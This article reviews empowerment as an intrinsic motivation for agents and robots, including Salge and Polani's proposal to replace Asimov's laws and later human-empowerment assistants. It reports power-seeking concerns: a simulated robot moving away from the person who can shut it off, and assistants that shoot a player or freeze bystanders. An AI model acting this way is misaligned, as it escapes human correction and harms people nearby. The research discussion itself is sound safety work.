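Each σᵢ measures how strongly the agent can push the world in one direction, compared with the noise. This is much quicker to compute, but it blurs sudden changes such as coming within reach of a box. The result also depends on the power P. With little power the simulated pendulum swings up, but with more it may stay hanging down, because a strong motor can reach every other position from there.

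Choosing the horizon is harder. An agent with too short a horizon can't tell a small room from an open field, but if the horizon is too long, the agent can reach every square of a maze from every other, so all squares have the same empowerment. Salge and colleagues call this second problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so powerful that they had to act through human heroes to find anything interesting to do. Jung and colleagues set the horizon, the length of a step and the amount of noise by trial and error for each task. Although empowerment has the same definition for every agent, a designer still has to adjust it to the task, which is part of the work it was meant to save.

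The agent also needs a model of its world, because empowerment depends on the results of actions it never takes. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that this makes empowerment harder to compute than most other measures of intrinsic motivation. It helps that the model only has to cover the agent's surroundings and that the agent can learn it as it goes. But uncertainty about an unfamiliar place looks like noise and lowers that place's empowerment, so the agent would tend to avoid places it hasn't explored. Jung and colleagues corrected for this by raising the score of actions with uncertain results.

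With this correction, an agent that started with no model learned to swing up and balance the pendulum within 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm rewarded for the task, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the possible states, but performed somewhat better in the end. The comparison was skewed in favour of empowerment, because its agent used a model that generalises from a few examples, while RMAX had to visit the cells of its grid one by one.

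### Influence that serves no purpose

An agent can have a lot of influence over something that doesn't matter. Klyubin and colleagues themselves gave an example in 2005. If an animal in total darkness could produce a flash its eyes could see, selection for empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not they were useful.

The measure also ignores goals set from outside. If the task is to drop the pole to the right, an agent that maximises empowerment will keep it upright. Klyubin and colleagues reply that the upright position is still a good place to wait for instructions, because it is easy to drop the pole from there but hard to raise it again. Similarly, a central square in a maze is a sensible place to wait to be given a destination.

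This is a good defence of empowerment as a default for when an agent has nothing else to do. It doesn't make empowerment a substitute for goals, and in 2013 Salge and colleagues considered it an open question how to combine the two. Jung and colleagues point out that their successful tasks were all about survival, meaning that the agent had to avoid states where it could no longer do anything. Success on those tasks is weak evidence about other kinds of task.

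A designer can steer the agent by choosing what its sensor reads. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in its definition of empowerment, using a sensor that selects the parts of the world the agent should try to control. But this brings back some of the task-specific design that Klyubin and colleagues wanted to avoid. Even their pole-balancing agent had a sensor that read only the pole's angle.

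### Work since 2024

By 2013 it was clear that greedy agents often behaved sensibly, but not why. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, including Polani and Tishby, offer an explanation in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2024). They show that when an agent's actions are weak, its empowerment depends on how sensitive later states of the world are to small changes in those actions. A pendulum balanced upright is very sensitive, since a slight push decides which way it falls. Maximising empowerment therefore leads a weak agent to states where small actions have large effects.

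Tiomkin and colleagues also connect empowerment to the Lyapunov exponent, a standard measure of how fast paths from two nearly identical starting points separate. This gives a practical way to compute empowerment, which they used to balance an inverted pendulum without a reward. SuPLE (2025), a robot-learning method, uses the sum of a system's positive Lyapunov exponents as its reward. The classical calculation of empowerment considers only small variations around taking no action. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) removes this restriction, so the agent's planned actions also affect the result.

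Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) changed what the measure counts in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, in response to the limits of the open-loop definition. In their version, the agent can react to what it senses on the way, and the whole path counts instead of only the end point. On the grid, an agent in the open with two steps has 25 distinguishable paths, or 4.64 bits, although they end on only 13 squares. In the corner it has 11 paths, or 3.46 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) follows their approach in a study of people's influence when a robot is present.

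In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) ask how much an agent's observations can influence the agent. They call this plasticity and define it with the same measure as empowerment, but with the direction of influence reversed. Their main result is that the two are in tension, so a designer who maximizes an agent's influence over what it observes may leave it less able to learn from those observations.

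## Empowerment in place of the Three Laws of Robotics

An agent that maximises only its own empowerment has no reason to consider anyone else. This didn't matter in the pendulum and bicycle simulations, which had no other agents, but a robot in a kitchen or on a hospital ward works around people. Salge and Polani (2017) propose in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that such a robot should also look after the empowerment of the person it works with.

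The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced the Three Laws in a 1942 story. A robot may not injure a person, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey people's orders unless that would break the law against harm. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other laws. Asimov later argued that the laws weren't new and only described what people want from any tool: safety, compliance and robustness.

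### Why written rules are hard for a robot

Salge and Polani share those aims but doubt that a robot could apply the laws as Asimov wrote them. To avoid harming people, a robot would have to know what harm is, and it senses the world so differently from a person that it may have no equivalent of the concept. It would also have to work out which facts about a situation are relevant to the rule. Following the law about orders would require even more understanding, because people can order a robot to do anything they can put into words.

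Part of this argument is out of date, since language models now understand most everyday instructions. But the ambiguity remains even for people with a good command of language. Lawyers, for example, still argue over what counts as harm.

In a University of Hertfordshire press release, *Generic, situation-aware guidelines to help robots co-exist successfully alongside humans* (2017), Salge points out that an emergency stop isn't always safe, because a robot that freezes on meeting resistance might be blocking someone's escape route. He and Polani wanted a guide that a robot could compute in any situation while doing its main job. They didn't claim it would be a complete ethics.

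### Three channels

Salge and Polani replace each law with the capacity of a channel:

- **Robot empowerment** is the capacity of the channel from the robot's actions to the robot's sensors. It replaces the law of self-preservation, because a trapped robot has little empowerment and a broken one has none.
- **Human empowerment** is the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the person's senses. It replaces the law against harm. The robot chooses its own actions to keep this capacity high, which means keeping the person alive, able to move and free of obstructions.
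- **Human-to-robot transfer empowerment** is the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. It replaces the law of obedience, and it is high when the person's behaviour makes a difference to what happens to the robot.

For example, suppose a person and a robot are several squares apart in a long corridor one square wide. Each can step left, step right or stay put, and each senses only its own position. In one step each can reach 3 squares, so robot empowerment and human empowerment are both 1.58 bits. If the robot stands next to the person, it blocks one of her moves, and human empowerment falls to 1 bit.

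Transfer empowerment is zero if the robot ignores the person's movements and 1.58 bits if it copies her every step. It is also 1.58 bits if the robot always does the opposite, because the measure depends only on how consistently it responds. Salge and Polani see this as a basis for giving commands, since a person who has learned how the robot responds can direct it with her own movements. This still falls short of obedience, because a robot that always retreats when beckoned and approaches when waved away has high transfer empowerment, but its owner has to learn to reverse her gestures.

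Transfer empowerment could also run the other way, from the robot's actions to the person's senses. Salge and Polani generally prefer the human-to-robot direction because the person and the robot can't both fully control the same thing, such as where the robot goes. Rewarding the robot for its influence on the person would give it an incentive to take control away from her.

### Simulated robots and a game companion

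In the paper's simulations, a person and a robot share a flat floor. The results are maps of one quantity across the robot's possible positions. A robot following the greedy rule would move towards higher values.

In one simulation, the robot switches itself off if it comes too close to the person. Its empowerment is zero within that distance and low just outside it, so a robot guided only by its own empowerment keeps away from her. The distance it keeps depends on how well it can predict her movements. When its model correctly predicts that she will move to the upper left, the area of low empowerment shifts that way, and the robot can safely stay closer behind her.

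The map of transfer empowerment for the same scene is different, with the highest values in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance. There she can stop the robot or leave it running by stepping towards it or away. In a variant where the robot copies her movements whenever it can see her, the highest values are further away, at places with a clear line of sight. Salge and Polani call this "operational proximity", meaning that the person can affect the robot wherever it is.

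To illustrate human empowerment, they added a laser beam that blocks the person's way but does not harm the robot. Her empowerment is highest when the robot's body interrupts the beam and lets her through. The robot has an incentive to block the beam only when she is close to it. Her empowerment is low when the robot is in her way, and the robot's position does not affect it when the robot is far from her.

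In 2016, Christian Guckelsberger, Salge and Simon Colton studied how the quantities work in combination, using a dungeon game. A computer-controlled companion accompanies the player and maximises a weighted sum of the quantities, looking two steps ahead. In one scene, two enemies threaten them both. The companion first gets out of danger, then shoots the enemy threatening the player, then the other. This breaks Asimov's order of priority, but the player has health to spare and the companion survives.

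In another scene, a companion driven only by its own empowerment did not follow the player into a narrow corridor, where it would have had fewer moves. It followed once the researchers added transfer empowerment from companion to player.

The companion also misbehaved in two ways, which Salge described in November 2017 in Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*. At first it stayed out of the player's line of fire, because its model assumed that the player acted at random and might shoot it at any moment. The researchers fixed this by changing the assumption, so that the model expected the player to do nothing that would destroy the companion's empowerment.

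The companion also occasionally shot the player. A player with ten health points could lose eight or nine of them and still do everything as before, so the companion's calculation did not count the damage as a loss. The researchers made lost health reduce the player's abilities and gave the player's empowerment more weight than the companion's. These changes worked in the game, but a real injury can hurt badly without limiting what someone can do in the next few seconds, and human empowerment calculated over a short horizon would not reflect it.

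The only physical robot in the 2017 paper dates from 2013. It used a hard-coded rule to follow a person and a map of its own empowerment to avoid walls and a narrow passage. It therefore tested self-preservation, but not the two quantities that involve the person. Salge told Quanta Magazine that computing a robot's and a person's channel capacities far enough ahead was still too slow for real-world use.

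### What Salge and Polani left open

It is unclear how a robot should weigh the three quantities. A strict ranking like Asimov's fails because almost anything the robot does changes human empowerment at least slightly, so the top-ranked quantity would decide almost every case. Salge and Polani also doubt that a strict ranking is desirable. They imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or let every robot on Earth be destroyed. Asimov's laws forbid the scratch, although losing all the robots would eventually harm many more people.

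A weighted sum avoids this, but then someone has to choose the weights. Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment over a long enough horizon would make the choice unnecessary. People build robots to extend their own options, so a sufficiently far-sighted robot would stay in working order and respond to people because both would help people later. The idea is attractive, but it needs a horizon much longer than the two or three steps used in these examples.

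A short horizon also keeps the robot from accounting for longer-term effects on the person. Salge and Polani compare the problem to environmental law, which restricts what people may do now to prevent damage later. They consider human empowerment best suited for now to keeping a robot from obstructing or endangering someone in the short term.

The robot also needs a model of the person that covers how to recognise her, what she can do and what she senses. The designer's choice of senses determines which of her abilities the robot protects. It also distinguishes human empowerment from transfer empowerment, which would be identical if person and robot both sensed everything. A robot that is still learning about people would tend to avoid them, as it would any unfamiliar place, so Salge and Polani suggest that it may need a period of socialisation, as young animals do.

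Finally, their calculation is open-loop, so it doesn't account for the robot reacting to the person along the way, which can greatly increase transfer empowerment. Process empowerment, described above, addresses this.

### How people perceive a self-motivated robot

Even a robot that behaves well is of little use if people dislike having it around. In *Human perception of intrinsically motivated autonomy in human-robot interaction* (2022), Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues, including Polani and Kerstin Dautenhahn, studied how people react to a robot with an intrinsic motivation. The robot maximised predictive information rather than empowerment. Predictive information is the mutual information between the robot's past and future sensor readings, and it is high when the readings are varied but predictable.

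The robot was a Sphero BB8, a small rolling ball with a head, modelled on a *Star Wars* character. It had two versions, one that kept adapting to increase its predictive information and one that had adapted beforehand and no longer learned. The 24 participants, mostly university staff and students, spent about five minutes with each version on a round table, nudging the robot with a wand, and had to work out whether the two behaved differently. The researchers chose this task because it doesn't suggest a purpose for the robot, and people who think they know a robot's purpose judge it by how well it serves that purpose.

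Participants rated the adapting robot 0.83 points warmer on a seven-point scale (p = 0.007). Psychologists use "warmth" for the impression that someone is friendly and trustworthy. Participants also found the adapting robot livelier, more human-like and more likeable, but ratings of competence and intelligence didn't differ significantly.

The robots' movements may account for some of this. The adapting robot set its wheel speeds directly and could reverse and wobble, while the other used a balancing controller and only rolled forwards. Scheunemann and colleagues admit this could explain why one seemed livelier. They still attribute the difference in warmth mainly to intrinsic motivation, because in their preliminary study the non-adapting robot had seemed livelier and the adapting one warmer. But that earlier difference in warmth wasn't statistically significant. Seeming warm also doesn't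 make a robot safe, since predictive information doesn't include a goal of protecting people.

### Does the robot seek power?

Many researchers worry about machines that accumulate influence. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) treats power-seeking by AI as a key safety risk. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would be "a general power-seeking agent". In a small example from the shutdown simulation, the robot's own empowerment draws it away from the only person who can switch it off.

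Salge answered in Quanta Magazine that the robot should look after the person's empowerment as well as its own. In the simulation, transfer empowerment makes the robot return to where the person can stop it. But the robot's behavior depends on how the different kinds of empowerment are weighted, and nobody has a principled way to set the weights.

A better answer is to maximise only the person's empowerment, as Ellis and colleagues do. This removes the robot's direct incentive to gain power, but an indirect one may remain. If Salge and Polani are right about long horizons, a far-sighted robot would still protect itself so that it could keep helping. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It derives an objective from human power and argues that corrigibility, a readiness to accept correction, would emerge from it without a separate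 rule.

### When people don't want more options

A robot that keeps people's options open may be slow to help them, or may even work against them. For example, someone who has decided to leave a room needs only one clear path, and three more are no use to her. If a man asks the robot to hide his cigarettes, he wants it to reduce his options.

*AvE* (2020), which Polani co-wrote with Du, Tiomkin and others, compared this approach with guessing what the person wants. Blocks trapped a simulated person in the centre of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person was going. One assistant inferred the goal from the person's movements. When it had only two candidate goals, one of them correct, the person always arrived, in 2.57 steps on average. With an assistant that maximised the person's empowerment, the person also always arrived, but took 4.8 steps.

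When the true goal wasn't one of the two candidates, however, goal inference succeeded only 55% of the time, because the assistant sometimes put a block on the place the person was trying to reach. The empowering assistant, which didn't need a list of goals, succeeded every time. Keeping someone's options open is thus a reasonable policy for an assistant unless it can tell what the person wants, in which case the policy is wasteful.

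*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) tries to bring empowerment closer to people's wishes. It replaces channel capacity with "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the actions a person actually takes and later states, so options the person never uses no longer count. The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment guarantees people a minimum average reward, but the proof assumes that their goals are spread evenly over all possible states, which real goals aren't. The change also has a drawback. If a woman never leaves her house, a robot that locks her front door doesn't reduce her effective empowerment, though it does reduce her empowerment as originally measured.

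Ellis and colleagues applied effective empowerment to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They trained it on existing programs, using a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was. The assistant learned to stop writing when the text was no longer predictable. Typing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant does that part and leaves the next real decision to the programmer.

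Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary model whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and 78% said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% of the ordinary model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Its suggestions were about half as long, which may be part of the reason. But in tests with a simulated programmer, it also did better than models trained to make short suggestions of a fixed length.

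The result is stronger support for stopping at decision points than for empowerment itself. Predictability sets only an upper limit on effective empowerment, since a surprising word may not affect the rest of the program. All the tasks were also competition problems, which differ from everyday programming.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, warns that optimising for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their long-term empowerment. It uses "empowerment" more broadly than Polani does, but describes the same conflict between what people want now and the options they have later.

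### Other people's options

Salge and Polani considered one robot and one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. On a grid of five by five squares, a simulated user and bystander walked to goals that kept changing, while an assistant moved boxes to help the user. The researchers compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They tested 100 layouts for each type of assistant, and the bystander lost empowerment in the following shares of them:

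| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an empowering assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, an assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not have helped the user.

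Yang and colleagues' definition counts any loss, however small. An assistant that helped and hindered the bystander equally often would score 50%, so the rates near one half may be weak evidence of harm. The bottom row is stronger evidence. The researchers suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze it to stop them. The empowering assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze it. Empowerment did harm bystanders, but on this evidence the usual alternative was no safer, and it was much worse when the assistant was powerful.

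One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 layouts. In 106 of them, the assistant had disempowered the bystander when it served only the user. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. There is also no correct way to weigh one person against another, and the assistant would have to know what every bystander can do.

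*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* directly addresses how to weigh people against one another. It measures a person's power by how wide a range of goals they can attain, and combines everyone's power into a single total designed to be fair across people and over time. This is the fullest reply so far to the objection about bystanders, but it replaces channel capacity with a different measure and requires a judgement about what is fair.

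### Polani's public statements on safety and risk

Polani made most of his public comments on robot safety alongside the 2017 paper. In *Generic, situation-aware guidelines to help robots co-exist successfully alongside humans*, released on 30 June 2017, he said that several of Asimov's original goals "might be addressable" through empowerment. He said that much of the public debate was about how difficult or impossible it is to control robots and keep them ethical, and that the paper discussed ways to express such requirements formally.

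The journal's publisher followed with a release, *Empowering robots for ethical behavior*, on 18 July 2017. In it, Polani said that public opinion swings from "enthusiasm for progress and downplaying any risks, to outright fear". He explained that the robot should "see the world through the eyes of the human", and that it keeps the human safe by acting to increase their empowerment.

In the July release, Salge said that people don't want robots to protect them oppressively, and that empowerment might become an important part of robots' ethical behaviour. He told Quanta Magazine that he was "a bit on the fence" about runaway AI and that jobs, privacy and democracy were probably more pressing concerns in the short term.

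The undated University of Hertfordshire web page *New ethical standards for robots* presents the two men's research as a contribution to the debate on safe and ethical AI, and describes the university as well placed to work with policymakers. Polani himself has said little in public about AI risk and has no widely reported position on regulation or governance.
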